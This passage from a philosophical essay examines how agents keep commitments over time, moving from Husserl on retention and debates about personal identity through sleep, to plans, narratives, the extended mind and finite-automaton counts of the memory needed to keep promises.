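Recollection is a different process from retention. If you run through "Frère Jacques" in your head this evening, the tune starts again from its first note, and each note you imagine has its own just-past notes. *Manic temporality* explains that, for Husserl, recollection makes a past event present again, whether you call it up or it springs to mind. You can start recalling the tune when you like, stop halfway or get the third note wrong. But you can't decide to retain the C while the D is sounding, and retaining it doesn't involve calling up a copy. *How to Analyze (Intentional) Consciousness in Terms of Meta-Belief and Temporal Awareness* quotes Husserl's word for retention, *Nachklang*, meaning a resonance or dying echo. He thought retention was immune to reasonable doubt, which nobody would claim for recollection.

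When D sounds, you retain both the note C and your hearing of it, and the step from the tune to a self depends on this. *Time-consciousness in computational phenomenology* similarly explains that Husserl cared so much about time because we experience objects as staying the same through changing appearances and experience consciousness itself as a flow. On Zahavi's reading, the process that holds the melody together also makes the hearing of it one continuous hearing that is yours, so you don't have to look up a record to find out who heard the first note. *Scale Matters* extends the structure to movement, since someone reaching for a cup needs, at every instant, some sense of where her hand has just been and where it is heading.

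A computer scientist may suspect that retention is just a recall window of a few seconds. *The Physics of 'Now'* describes a robot with such a window, a row of registers in which a record's position shows its age. These registers do much of what retention does. A phenomenologist would object that copies lying side by side are not an experience of succession. That may be right, but inspecting the registers could not settle it. In any case, some effect of the C has to survive in the listener until the D arrives, or she could not hear the D as the second note. Retention therefore needs an internal state, though not an archive.

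### Why the subject does not check

Klein, a psychologist, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what people rely on when they take themselves to be the same person. His 2014 paper distinguishes two selves that the question "Am I still the same person?" can be about. One is the self as an object, meaning my body, character and memories, which I can check against scars, photographs and old letters. The other is the self as a subject, meaning whoever is doing the checking.

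Klein argues that I cannot compare my present subjectivity with a stored copy of it, because I would have to attend to both. As soon as I attend to myself, I become an object, and the subject who is attending is again not among the things I see. Yet people do feel that the "I" that looks at the photographs is unchanged, however much the face in them has altered. Klein concludes that they apprehend this sameness directly, without inferring it from evidence. He concedes that such a feeling is not obviously measurable.

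Some patients cannot recall a single event of their lives and still feel continuous over time. Their cases fit this theory well, but they also fit other theories, because such patients often keep accurate knowledge of their own character.

Klein's argument concerns the sense of continuity, so it does not show that the subject persists. He sets numerical identity aside because he thinks it requires a thing to have exactly the same properties at both times, which no changing thing could do. Most philosophers would say it requires less, since a poker that is hot at noon and cold at midnight is still one poker. Whether the subject really is the same one therefore remains open, and the feeling of sameness is not enough to settle it. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Immanuel Kant describes an elastic ball that strikes another and passes on its whole motion. He then imagines a row of thinking substances,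 each of which passes on its whole state, including its consciousness, to the next. The last would be aware of all the earlier states as its own, though it was not the substance that first had them. If the feeling of sameness involves no checking, it would be just as convincing to the last substance in the row.

### The dreamless night

Retention lasts seconds. During the curtain call you can recall the overture, but you no longer retain it. This short span matters little while you are awake, because each moment's retention overlaps with the next and so keeps the stream of experience continuous all day. The stream stops when you fall into dreamless sleep.

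The links that retention makes are too short to last through a night's sleep. Longo and Montévil think that all organisms have a rudimentary form of retention. Their paper *Protention and retention in biological systems* (2010) models it on relaxation, the way a disturbed physical system settles down. In the simplest kind of relaxation, the disturbance shrinks by the same proportion in each unit of time. If retention halved every two seconds, for example, about a thousandth would be left after twenty seconds, and eight hours of sleep would halve it 14,400 times.

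Longer bodily rhythms might help with the feeling of continuity. Davis and colleagues report the worry that processes lasting a second or less are too brief to support it. They answer that the body also monitors slower cycles, such as digestion, and that signals from inside the body stay much the same for years. They found no study that directly tested whether losing such signals disturbs a person's sense of continuity. A constant signal that nobody feels during sleep also doesn't restore the stream of experience that sleep interrupts.

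Descartes avoided the gap by holding that the soul always thinks, even when we don't remember it afterwards. Locke replied that "every drowsy nod" shakes that doctrine. Some philosophers still suspect that dreamless sleep contains faint experience, but deep anaesthesia is a harder case for them.

One can also accept the gap. Galen Strawson holds that a subject lasts only as long as an unbroken stretch of experience, so each of us is a succession of short-lived selves. Klein's 2012 paper opens with a precedent from the Earl of Shaftesbury, who in 1698 was content to "lose self every hour, and be 20 successive selfs" as long as he kept his "opinion", meaning his outlook and moral character. Under this arrangement, the archivist's ban on copying would still hold, because each of the day's successive selves would refuse to copy even though none of them made the promise.

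Zahavi does not think an unbroken stream of experience is necessary. He holds that last night's experience and this morning's belong to one self if they share the same first-person character. But your experiences and mine both have a first-person character, and they belong to different people. He still has to explain why this morning's experiences belong with last night's and don't merely resemble them.

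Barry Dainton answers in *The Phenomenal Self* (2008) that a sleeper has stopped having experiences but keeps the capacity for them. He takes a self to be a bundle of such capacities. Your capacities for sight and hearing belong to one self because, if you used them together, you would see the pianist and hear the piano in a single experience. Capacities at two neighbouring moments belong to one self if using them at both would produce experiences that flow into each other, as hearing a C flows into hearing the D that follows. A sleeper experiences nothing during two neighbouring seconds of the night, but if she had been awake, her experience in the first would have flowed into her experience in the second. The same is true of every such pair until she wakes, so a chain of overlaps that would have occurred connects her last thought at night to her first in the morning. For anaesthesia, Dainton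 can say that the drug blocks the capacity without destroying it, as a locked lid stops anyone playing a piano.

Animalists have less to explain about sleep and anaesthesia. A sleeping animal keeps breathing, and an anaesthetised one may need a ventilator, but its heart beats and its cells go on working. Biological activity can also be interrupted, however. Wood frogs spend part of the winter frozen, with no heartbeat, and revive in spring. Peter van Inwagen, considering a frozen cat, distinguished a suspended life from one disrupted for good, based on whether the creature's structure allows its life to start again.

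### Traces of a history

Both answers seem to reintroduce something stored. A sleeper's dormant capacity for experience must have a basis, presumably in how their neurons connect, and a frozen frog can revive only because its tissues have kept their arrangement. A memory theorist might say that both answers still describe a chain of stored states, just without memories.

Not everything an agent stores is a record of its past. A sugar lump stays soluble overnight, but its solubility doesn't record anything that happened to it. Someone who says that persistence needs no stored past may mean only that it needs no recall, which Reid, Olson, Zahavi and Dainton would all accept. A stronger claim is that persistence needs no trace of the agent's particular history. The strongest is that no structure has to carry over at all. Only a partless self like Reid's could persist in that way, and Kant's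 row of substances shows how little could count as evidence that such a self had persisted overnight.

In real brains, the capacity for experience comes with traces of past experience, because experience shapes the wiring that makes further experience possible. Davis and colleagues discuss "Rilkean" memories, which remain in the way someone moves or holds herself after the content of an experience has gone. They also propose that activity in the default mode network, a set of brain regions that is busiest when people attend to nothing in particular, depends on its own earlier activity, so that the past keeps shaping each new state. A woman who could recall nothing would still be shaped by much of her past.

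To find out whether the traces matter to persistence, we have to imagine them gone. Bernard Williams did so in *The Self and the Future* (1970). Someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, but that you will first lose all your memories and then acquire someone else's. Few people would find either change reassuring, because they would still expect to be the one in pain. Animalists would predict this, and so would Dainton if the capacity for experience lasted throughout. But Williams also showed that when we tell much the same story as an exchange of bodies, people expect to go where their memories go. The fear is therefore some evidence that we can conceive of persisting without traces, but poor evidence that we would actually persist without them.

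The answer is clearer for commitments. If surgeons returned the archivist's brain to generic human wiring, she might persist, and she might feel perfectly continuous, but she would hand the diary to the first reader who asked for a copy. Neither retention nor a bare capacity for experience preserves the ban, so it has to leave a trace somewhere, in her habits or in a file.

Sara Incao, Alessandra Sciutti and Gallagher argued in 2025 that the opposite experiment, which keeps the archive but leaves out the subject, must fail. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) reports their view that autobiographical memory and narrative are products of reflection and rest on a more basic, pre-reflective self-monitoring, which has the structure of Husserl's retention and protention. A body realises this self-monitoring through the continuity of its movement and of its sense of its own position,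 not through stored episodes. On this view, adding memory to a system that lacks such self-monitoring cannot give it self-continuity. Zare accepts the point as an amendment to a theory that gives stored history a role, so stored history keeps that role but depends on the self-monitoring beneath it.

The objection is to the order in which the layers are built, not to robots themselves. *Synthesizing the temporal self* surveys robots with episodic memory, which engineers have used for planning and to keep new learning from erasing what was learned before. A robot that senses its own joints and corrects its reach as it moves may already have part of the lower layer, at least in function.

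Their claim is plausible if it is about the sense of continuity, and R.B., the injured cyclist whose accurate memories did not feel like his own, seems to support it. But his case also raises a problem for them. Nothing suggests that he had lost the flow of present experience, so an intact lower layer did not make the recalled scenes feel like his either. The claim is much weaker if it is about persistence, since an oak persists without any self-monitoring. A promise can also be kept without either layer, as when the archivist's successor follows the contract in the file.

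## Unity made by plans, commitments and life stories

When the archivist turns away a reader who wants to copy the diary, she acts on a decision she made years before. Several philosophers think such conduct unifies an agent over time, either because the agent makes plans and carries them out or because it lives its life as a story in which the earlier parts explain the later ones. All of these views require the agent to store something, but how much ranges from a single rule to an autobiography.

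### One body to act with

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Christine Korsgaard (1989) replies to Derek Parfit. She argues that even if Parfit is right that no deep fact makes you the same subject as the person who will have your body next year, you still have practical reasons to regard that person as the same agent. She starts by asking what makes you one agent at this moment.

She takes an example from people with split brains, whose hemispheres no longer communicate in the usual way because surgeons have cut the nerves that join them. One such man tried to hug his wife with one arm and fend her off with the other. If his hemispheres had kept controlling his arms in opposing ways, neither action would have succeeded. Everyone has conflicting desires and only one body to act with, so everyone has to settle on one thing to do. Deliberation also unifies a person, because when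 you make up your mind, you choose among your desires for reasons, as if you were something over and above them, rather than waiting to see which desire wins.

Korsgaard extends this over time by looking at what people choose. Careers and friendships take years, and even a trivial act reaches a little way into the future. Someone who fills a kettle is counting on her later self to make the tea. Korsgaard thinks a merely present self would have nothing definite to want, so it makes no sense to picture one that first decides what it wants and then asks whether to cooperate with later selves. "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead", she writes, which reverses the usual order of explanation.

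She treats memory as just one way of knowing what happened, and amnesia as a loss of knowledge. Authorship matters more to her. A belief that you worked out or endorsed is more truly yours than one you picked up in childhood and never examined. Someone who chooses surgery to cure her cowardice can change a great deal and remain herself, but the same change would threaten her identity if a surgeon imposed it. Such an agent therefore needs to store the ends and plans it has chosen, but not the memory of choosing them.

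Forgetting does make it hard to recognize which convictions you authored. After thirty years, a conviction you once argued your way to may feel exactly like one you absorbed from your parents, because you can no longer recall the history that distinguishes them. Korsgaard allows that you can make an unexamined desire more your own by reflecting on it and endorsing it. You would have to do that for reasons you have now.

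In *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, Anomaly (2008) rejects the strategy of accepting Parfit's metaphysics but resisting his practical conclusions on practical grounds. Needing to think of yourself as one agent doesn't prove that you are one, but Korsgaard doesn't claim to have found a hidden fact about persistence. She accepts that groups can also become agents, and that people whose bodies were replicated in new matter every year could still be persons if they could carry out plans and keep up relationships. Her argument explains why the woman in the archive in 2056 should treat the promise as hers to keep, but it leaves open whether the subject who made it still exists.

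### Settling things in advance

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) describes in more detail how one decision can govern later conduct. Suppose that on Monday you decide to take the 8.40 train on Friday. You then normally stop asking whether to go. You turn down a nine o'clock dentist's appointment because it would clash, and you start thinking about tickets and an alarm clock. Intentions resist reconsideration, rule out options that don't fit with them and raise problems for further planning. People deliberate slowly, so they do some of it in advance by forming intentions. A being that could instantly and effortlessly work out the best thing to do at every moment would have much less use for them.

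On Friday morning you need to know which train you decided on and that the question is settled. You don't need to go over your reasons again, which is much of the benefit of having decided. But this resistance to reconsidering is supposed to have limits. If your colleague moves the meeting to Tuesday, you no longer have a reason to take the Friday train, and you will notice this only if you know that the train was for the meeting. So you can carry out a plan if you know only its content, but you need to know at least some of the reasons for it to tell when to drop it.

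Bratman also denied that an intention simply adds a new reason for doing what you intend. If it did, you could make a foolish act reasonable just by intending it. So when the original reasons for an intention are gone, the intention can't easily replace them.

In *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, Ferrero (2022) points out that agents can act and change their minds only in the present. He calls this moving centre of thought and action, which spans a few seconds, the "temporal self". Monday's self can only indirectly influence whether the agent gets out of bed on Friday, like an engineer who has launched a spacecraft and can no longer steer it.

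The Friday self may no longer share Monday's practical standpoint, Ferrero's term for the cares, values and plans that determine which conduct counts as the agent's own. She might try to persuade herself by saying that Monday's decision was hers, which Ferrero reads in two ways. If she means that she has existed continuously since Monday, she is right, but people can also exist continuously through a complete change of values. If she means that she is committed to holding her life together, she has a reason to go along with the decision. But that commitment is itself part of the standpoint she is supposed to share with her earlier self, so this reason will not persuade someone who no longer has the commitment.

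Ferrero concludes that a person becomes one with her earlier self by taking up its standpoint now. The earlier self could only invite her to do so. People accept such invitations from moment to moment without noticing. Existing continuously is not enough to create this shared standpoint. A pigeon that pecks at seeds all morning exists the whole time and is better fed by evening as a result, but its pecks are not part of a plan.

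Selves who don't share a standpoint can still cooperate, as neighbours do when they repair a fence between their gardens. Ferrero says such selves are a "we" rather than an "I". An agent can also force its later selves to comply, for example by putting the alarm clock out of reach, but Ferrero regards this as a last resort.

Ferrero doesn't think these units must last a lifetime. He imagines agents who live in a stable place, repeat the same tasks every day and never have to think beyond 24 hours. If someone asked one of them to save for retirement, she could reasonably treat the pensioner she will become as a separate party to negotiate with. Units can also overlap. In an example of Parfit's, a young Russian nobleman is a socialist but expects to lose his ideals. If he changes slowly, his middle-aged self may share some projects with the young man and others with the old man, even though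 those two share none. Reid's general and boy were related in a similar way, but the overlap causes no contradiction here. Ferrero is not defining what it is to be numerically the same person, so the old nobleman still owes the young one's debts.

Ferrero notes that parts of the remote past may drop out of the unit because the agent forgets them or stops caring about them. A limit on memory can therefore shorten these units without shortening the agent's life. For two times to belong to one unit, the agent has to carry over its intention along with enough of the surrounding outlook for the later self to see the project as its own and continue it.

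### A life as a story

Marya Schechtman sets the most demanding conditions. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), she separates the question of whether someone is the same person as before from the question of which actions, experiences and traits are truly that person's own, and uses narrative to answer the second. A person has an identity in this sense if she understands her experiences as parts of an unfolding life. She must be able to explain parts of that life when needed, and her account must broadly fit the facts, which rules out the story of a man who believes he is Napoleon.

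This requires an autobiography, though not a complete one. Much of it can be semantic memory. A nurse who knows that she trained in Porto and left after a quarrel with her sister can make sense of her life without re-living the quarrel. In her later work, Schechtman also requires less explicit storytelling. Ferrero cites her view that such self-conceptions operate largely implicitly and automatically. In 2014 Schechtman compared personal identity to a piece of music, and she discusses the comparison in the interview *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*. A melody's structure unfolds over time, and a listener can follow it without describing it.

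Camp, in *Stories and Selves*, agrees that stories help people understand events afterwards and give them templates for acting. But she points out that the events in a story get their meaning from what they contribute to its ending. In 2040, the archivist doesn't know whether her promise began a long friendship with the family or a quarrel that will end in court. Casting herself as a loyal friend may help her keep her word, but nobody can yet say what part the promise plays in her life. An intention to deliver the diary avoids this problem because its content is already complete.

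### A vow and its reasons

At twenty-five, Ines vows never to keep alcohol in her house. Over the next thirty years, she forgets how she came to make the vow.

At first she loses only the episodic memory. She can't picture the evening when she made the vow, but she knows that she made it and why. On Bratman's account, she has lost nothing important.

After a while she also forgets that it was a vow. She just doesn't keep alcohol in the house, and guests who bring wine take the leftovers home. Her intention remains, though she no longer remembers forming it. This needs no special mechanism, since a rule and a record of its origin are different pieces of information, and an agent can keep one without the other. When she plans a party, the rule still settles whether to serve alcohol. But if she takes it for a mere preference, she may give it up more easily than she would a vow.

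By this time she has forgotten her reason too. She might have made the vow for any of these reasons:

- Her brother Daniel, who was recovering from alcoholism, had just moved in.
- Her dying father, who had been a drinker, had asked her to promise.
- She had noticed that she was drinking alone at night.

If Ines made the vow for Daniel's sake, it stopped serving its purpose when he moved to Lisbon in 2004, though while he lived with her even keeping a bottle overnight for a neighbour would have been a serious breach. If she promised her father, Daniel's move changed nothing, and the only person who could have released her is dead. If she was worried about her own drinking, the vow may matter most on the evenings when it seems least necessary. The wording is the same in every case, so without the reason Ines can't tell whether cooking sherry counts, what would justify an exception or whether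 the vow still serves a purpose. She may keep it for another thirty years for Daniel's sake, even though he now keeps wine in his own home.

Her intention may even have become more stable, but unhelpfully, because she has forgotten that the vow was for Daniel and nothing about him can now prompt her to reconsider it. If she had remembered, his departure would have made her think again. As it is, she could visit him in Lisbon, drink his wine and come home to an empty cupboard without seeing any connection.

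Beliefs can outlive their grounds in a similar way. In an experiment that Lee Ross and colleagues published in 1975, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told them how well they had done, then later revealed that the scores were invented. Many participants still rated their ability in line with those scores. The philosopher Gilbert Harman suggested that people don't keep track of what their beliefs rest on, so they keep a belief even after its support is removed. He thought this was often sensible for creatures with limited memories, since keeping every justification would clutter their minds. If intentions work like this, Ines's case may be ordinary.

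Keeping the rule is not obviously irrational. She could argue that she wouldn't have adopted such a strict rule without a good reason. That argument relies on her younger self's judgment, so its strength depends on how sensible she was at twenty-five. At best, it is evidence that she had a good reason then, not that the reason still applies. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, would add that a vow can bind someone less if her connections to the person who made it have weakened.

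Ines might also find that she sleeps better without wine in the house, and decide to keep the rule for that reason. On Korsgaard's account, this makes the rule her own again. But it seems more natural to call it a new commitment with the old wording, because it would lapse if she started sleeping badly anyway. It is hard to say whether she still shares a standpoint with her younger self, because she has kept the rule but lost the concern for Daniel that gave it a place among her other aims. In Schechtman's terms, the rule has become a part of her life that she can't explain.

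### Keeping promises without a story

In *Against Narrativity*, Strawson (2004) argues against the claims that people naturally experience their lives as narratives and that they ought to. He says that he doesn't live his own life as a story and is none the worse for it. He calls people Diachronic if they naturally think of their self as something that was there in the past and will be there in the future, and Episodic if they don't. He considers himself Episodic. For example, he remembers falling out of a boat, and remembers it from the inside, with the water rushing up toward him. He knows that this happened to the human being Galen Strawson, but he has no sense that the self now thinking about it was there.

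Strawson does not object to practical planning. Some writers call making coffee a narrative because you have to think ahead and do things in the right order, and he replies that the claim is trivial in this sense. He objects to the idea that a good life requires looking for a pattern in one's life and telling it as a story. He thinks this habit usually does more harm than good, partly because retelling distorts. John Dean, President Nixon's former lawyer, testified at the Watergate hearings about their conversations. The tapes later confirmed that he had been right about people's basic positions but often wrong about what they had said. Strawson also cites research suggesting that every conscious recall alters the memory. If so, someone who relies on retelling her past to unify her life may be making her memory of it less accurate.

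Strawson thinks the past matters through its effects on how someone is now. Musicians play better because of practice sessions they don't recall. Michel de Montaigne thought his memory "grotesquely faulty" and complained that people judged his affection by it, though he believed he was better at friendship than at anything else.

Montaigne's example is convincing for loyalty, but less so for particular promises. A friend who loves you but forgets to meet you at the station at six has still let you down. However loyal he is, he needs some record of the time. But Strawson does have factual knowledge of his past. An Episodic can know that the human being who bears his name promised to be at the station, accept that this binds him, and go. He needs semantic memory and a willingness to honour the promise, but he doesn't need to feel that his present self was there when he made it.

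That willingness could give way. *Episodic Ethics* (2007), a later paper by Strawson, opens with a line from Emily Dickinson, who decides not to send a note because "the mind is such a new place, last night feels obsolete". A promise is supposed to hold even when the night before feels obsolete. *Spectator to One's Own Life* presses this worry against Strawson, arguing that a life without any sense of extension over time would necessarily lack the capacity for integrity and would probably be psychologically fragmented. It adds that his case rests mainly on his report of his own experience.

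In *Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy*, Mackenzie and Poltera (2010) reply with the case of Elyn Saks, who wrote a memoir of her schizophrenia. They use her case to question whether the idea of an Episodic self is coherent, and to argue that a flourishing life needs the capacity to integrate one's experiences into a narrative. They also think it counts against narrative theories with very strict conditions.

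Saks's memoir is good evidence that losing this capacity can be terrible, but much weaker evidence about Strawson, who reports a stable personality and knows that he has a past. The charge about integrity is harder to answer if integrity means standing by your word because it is yours. But to stand by your word you must accept that it binds you now, and Strawson's report gives no reason to think that an Episodic can't do this. Strawson's objection therefore succeeds against the strong thesis in Schechtman's early work that a person's self-conception must have the form of a "conventional, linear narrative", but it does little to undermine Bratman's view. Ferrero agrees with Strawson that people can choose how far to integrate their lives, but denies that closer integration tends to be harmful. He could also describe an Episodic who keeps his promises as a succession of selves who cooperate.

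### Otto's notebook

If Ines had written "no alcohol in the house while Daniel lives here" on a card inside the cupboard door, she would have known why she made the vow and when she could end it. A card with only the rule would have left her as puzzled as before.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a record like this can be part of its owner's mind. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him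 what biological memory does for her.

They don't claim this for every piece of paper. They point to four features of Otto's case:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically endorses what he reads there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

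They were unsure whether the fourth was necessary, since someone might acquire a belief without ever consciously endorsing it.

Ines's card probably fails the first condition, and so does the archivist's contract, which may sit unread in a file for thirty years. Otto's notebook meets the condition because he uses it all day, but most records that people make to preserve long commitments are meant for rare occasions.

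A common objection is that when Otto reads the address, he trusts whoever wrote it, in this case himself, as he would trust a passer-by who told him. Kim Sterelny argued in 2004 that other people can also reach such records, so a careful user has to guard against tampering. This is a problem for the third condition, because if Otto stops to check whether an entry is genuine, he no longer endorses it automatically. If he never checks, someone who gets hold of the notebook can give him a false belief or a promise that he never made. The fourth condition would exclude the forgery, but Otto can't tell by reading an entry whether it meets that condition.

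Biological memory is not secure either, since leading questions can plant false memories. Another reply is that relying on your own past decisions already resembles relying on another person. Edward Hinchman argued in 2003 that someone who follows through on an intention trusts the self who formed it. If so, a record isn't outside the agent merely because it resembles testimony. But Otto can always ask whether he wrote an entry himself, while Inga hardly ever has reason to wonder whose memory she is consulting.

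The comparison with testimony also works differently for promises than for addresses. Otto can use the address whoever wrote it, as long as it is correct. But if he reads "give Ruth £500 on Friday", he needs to know whose commitment it is. From a stranger it would be a request or an instruction, and he could refuse without breaking his word. If he promised Ruth the money himself, he owes it. A colleague who witnessed the promise could tell him about it as well as the notebook could. So a record can show someone that she is bound by a promise without being part of her memory, but it can't make her the person who gave the promise.

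### A longer agent or a longer reach

Clark and Chalmers were willing to say that the agent extends along with the mind. They described Otto as a coupling of a biological organism and external resources, and suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings can sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. An animalist such as Eric Olson would deny that the notebook is part of Otto, however much he depends on it.

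If the archivist's successor carries out her contract after her death, nobody would say that the archivist has become her successor. Ferrero describes a more extreme case, in which agents exist for only a moment but can foresee distant effects. They could leave their plans on public record for later agents to find and carry out. Such an agent might affect events centuries later, though it would last no longer than a single action. A record can therefore lengthen a commitment horizon without lengthening a persistence horizon.

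Suppose instead that the archivist lives to 2056, loses her memory and reads the file every morning, as Otto reads his notebook. The file's words have not changed, so if it has become part of her, that is because of how she uses it. A memory theorist who accepts any reliable cause as a link between earlier and later selves could count the file as such a link. One who requires the normal cause would say that it only informs her about her past. On either view, she can still deliver the diary on the right day, and if the file gives the family's reasons, she can also tell whether they would still want her to.

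States depend on records far more than Otto does. Korsgaard compares a person to a state. In her terms, a nation is a people with a shared history, and it becomes a state only when it adopts ways of making decisions and planning as one. In October 1943, Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that Portugal had agreed to let Britain use bases in the Azores, and he traced the agreement to a treaty of 1373 between Edward III and King Ferdinand. Portugal was fighting Castile when the treaty was made, and that war was long over by 1943. If an archive is part of any agent, it is part of a state, which has hardly any other way to remember a treaty. But the treaty had an effect in 1943 only because both governments were willing to treat a medieval king's promise as their own.

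## What a finite number of internal states can and cannot do

When Churchill invoked the treaty of 1373, both governments needed to know that it existed, what it required and that it was still in force, but not why Edward III had wanted an ally. Many different versions of fourteenth-century history would have led to the same conduct in 1943, as long as each left the same treaty behind.

Computer scientists describe all memory by how an agent's internal state sorts its possible pasts into groups. If two pasts leave the agent in the same state, it will act the same way after either of them, whatever happens next. The agent therefore remembers only the differences between possible pasts that its state preserves, whether that state is a vivid recollection, a known fact or a habit. This definition doesn't settle whether the agent persists or feels that it does, but it lets us work out exactly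 what an agent has to store to keep its word.

### The smallest machine for a strategy

Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, defines a finite automaton for a player in a repeated game by four things:

- *M*, a finite set of states
- *q*₁, the state it starts in
- *f*, an action function, which gives an action for each state
- *g*, a transition function, which gives the next state for each combination of present state and what the other players have just done

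At step *t* the machine performs the action *f*(*q*ₜ). It then observes the others' actions, *b*ₜ, and moves to the state *q*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*q*ₜ, *b*ₜ). The machine's size is the number of states in *M*. For an agent working with an archive instead of rival players, *b*ₜ can be whatever the agent observes at that step.

Machines of different sizes can behave identically. An engineer could add a second latch to the thermostat and connect it to nothing, which would double the number of states without changing what the thermostat does. To find the smallest machine, Neyman starts from a strategy, which is a complete rule for what to do after every possible past. After any particular past, the part of the strategy that still lies ahead is itself a strategy, and we can call it the continuation. Neyman's result is that the smallest machine has exactly as many states as the strategy has different continuations.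 (He counts only pasts that the agent could have reached by following the strategy.)

If two pasts have different continuations, some series of future observations would lead to different actions after one than after the other. A machine that was in the same state after both pasts would respond to those observations in the same way, so the machine must have at least one state for each continuation. One state for each is also enough. In each state, the machine takes the first action of the corresponding continuation, and after the next observation it moves to the state for the continuation that remains.

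For the thermostat, a past with one alarm and a past with forty have the same continuation, because in both cases the lamp will light at every future test. A past with no alarm has a different continuation, so there are two in total, one for each position of the latch.

No finite machine can follow a strategy that has infinitely many different continuations. Suppose someone promises to write to a friend after one day, then two days after that, then three, with the gap growing by a day each time forever. The remaining gaps are different after each letter, so the promise has infinitely many continuations. Without a clock or other outside help, an agent with a fixed number of states will eventually write on the wrong day.

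### What the three promises cost

The archivist's ban on copying requires her to refuse from now on, whatever has happened so far. She therefore needs only one internal state to follow it, whether for thirty years or forever.

She has promised to write to the family if a second volume turns up. If she can write as soon as she sees the volume, she needs only two states to keep the promise, "not yet" and "done". In Neyman's machines the action depends only on the state, so one of them would need a third state in which it writes the letter. In both cases, the number of states does not grow with the length of the wait.

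Meeting the deadline requires many more states. Suppose that every day in the archive looks the same, and that a machine with no clock or source of randomness must keep the diary until day *T* and hand it over on that day. If the machine is in the same state on two days before the deadline, such as days 5 and 9, it will also be in the same state on days 6 and 10, and so on. Its state on day *T* − 4 will therefore match its state on day *T*, so it will hand over the diary four days early. The same argument applies to any two days up to the deadline, so the machine needs at least *T* different states.

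There are 10,958 days between 1 October 2026 and 1 October 2056, so a machine that counts days needs 10,958 states. A row of *n* switches has 2ⁿ possible settings, so 14 switches (14 bits) are enough. Counting in seconds takes about 947 million states, or 30 bits. A deadline a hundred times further away, counted in days, would need only 21 bits. If the archivist keeps all three promises at once, the numbers of states multiply to about 22,000, which fits into 15 bits.

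The standing rule needs only one state because the ban is in the machine's action function, which the count leaves out. A machine with one state stores nothing about its past, because nothing that happens to it can change its state. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) likewise does not count the complexity of describing the transition function. If we include the archivist's life before the promise, she needs two states, because she could have reached 2027 with or without having promised, and she would treat readers differently in the two cases. The counts above are therefore for keeping a promise, once given, by an agent already set up to keep it. A machine built to refuse would have refused whatever its past, which may also be why it seems odd to say that it is keeping its word.

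An agent can track a deadline with fewer states if it accepts less precision. Suppose a machine has two states, "keep" and "deliver", and switches from the first to the second with probability 1/*T* each day. It will wait *T* days on average, which is thirty years in the archivist's case, but the standard deviation is also about thirty years. There is a 28% chance that the machine will deliver the diary to the library within ten years, and a 14% chance that it will not have done so after sixty. It will deliver on the right day about once in 30,000 attempts.

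Adding states makes the length of the wait less variable. With 100 waiting states in a row, each passing to the next with probability 100/*T* a day, the average wait is still thirty years, but the standard deviation falls to three years. Reducing the standard deviation to a month would take about 10,100 states in this design, almost as many as counting the days exactly would need.

An agent with an outside clock doesn't need to use its own states to count. With a calendar on the wall, the archivist can follow the rule "deliver the diary when the calendar says 1 October 2056", which takes one state. Berg and colleagues treat any rule that changes with time as assuming an external clock that doesn't count toward the agent's memory. An agent that has to keep its own clock needs extra memory, which they put at a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps. When the archivist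 uses a calendar, the count is still kept, but by somebody else or by the Earth's rotation.

### How copying wears a promise away

Fourteen bits is a tiny amount of storage, so size alone will rarely prevent an agent from keeping a long promise. A greater danger is that stored information changes when it shouldn't. Clerks make mistakes when they copy a register, and computers have to keep moving old files to new equipment.

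Suppose that each copying has a 1% chance of corrupting a commitment, and that nobody can recover it afterwards. The chance that it survives *n* copyings is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half after 69.

Now suppose that the agent keeps three copies. In each round it recopies all three, compares them, and corrects any copy that disagrees with the other two. The commitment survives the round unless at least two copies go wrong at once, which has a probability of

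3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The commitment now has even odds of surviving about 2,300 rounds. Each further pair of copies multiplies that number by about thirty. The last column of the table below shows the chance that a promise lasts from 2026 to 2056 with one round of copying a day.

| Copies | Chance of loss in each round | Rounds with even odds of survival | Chance of surviving 10,958 rounds |
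|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 | practically zero |
| 3 | 0.03% | about 2,300 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.001% | about 70,000 | 90% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | about 2 million | 99.6% |

Seven poor copies can preserve a one-bit promise for thirty years in half the space of the archivist's day counter.

The improvement depends on frequent repair. Suppose three clerks each keep recopying their own version and compare them only after 69 rounds. Each version then has an even chance of being sound, and the majority of the three is no more reliable than a single clerk. If they wait longer, the majority becomes less reliable than a single clerk.

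The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently, but a single fire can destroy every copy in a building, and a person who has misunderstood the promise may "correct" the accurate copies when she compares them. A paper contract doesn't need daily copying, but if it sits unread in a file, nobody repairs it either. A flood in 2031 could destroy it without anyone noticing until 2056.

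The amount of information matters indirectly, because a larger store has more parts that can fail. If each of the 14 switches in the day counter has a 1% chance of flipping every day, the count has even odds of containing an error after five days. That error could move the deadline by anything from one day, if it is in the smallest switch, to more than 22 years, if it is in the largest. Standing rules have another advantage over deadlines here, since a rule like the ban on copying has no count to corrupt.

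### Evidence that never adds up

A limit on internal states is more damaging when a commitment depends on facts the agent has to learn. Suppose the archivist has agreed to enforce the ban only if most of the family want it. Relatives write to her from time to time, and she cannot tell how representative they are. Each letter has a 60% chance of supporting the ban if the majority supports it, and a 40% chance if the majority opposes it. Before any letters arrive, she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely.

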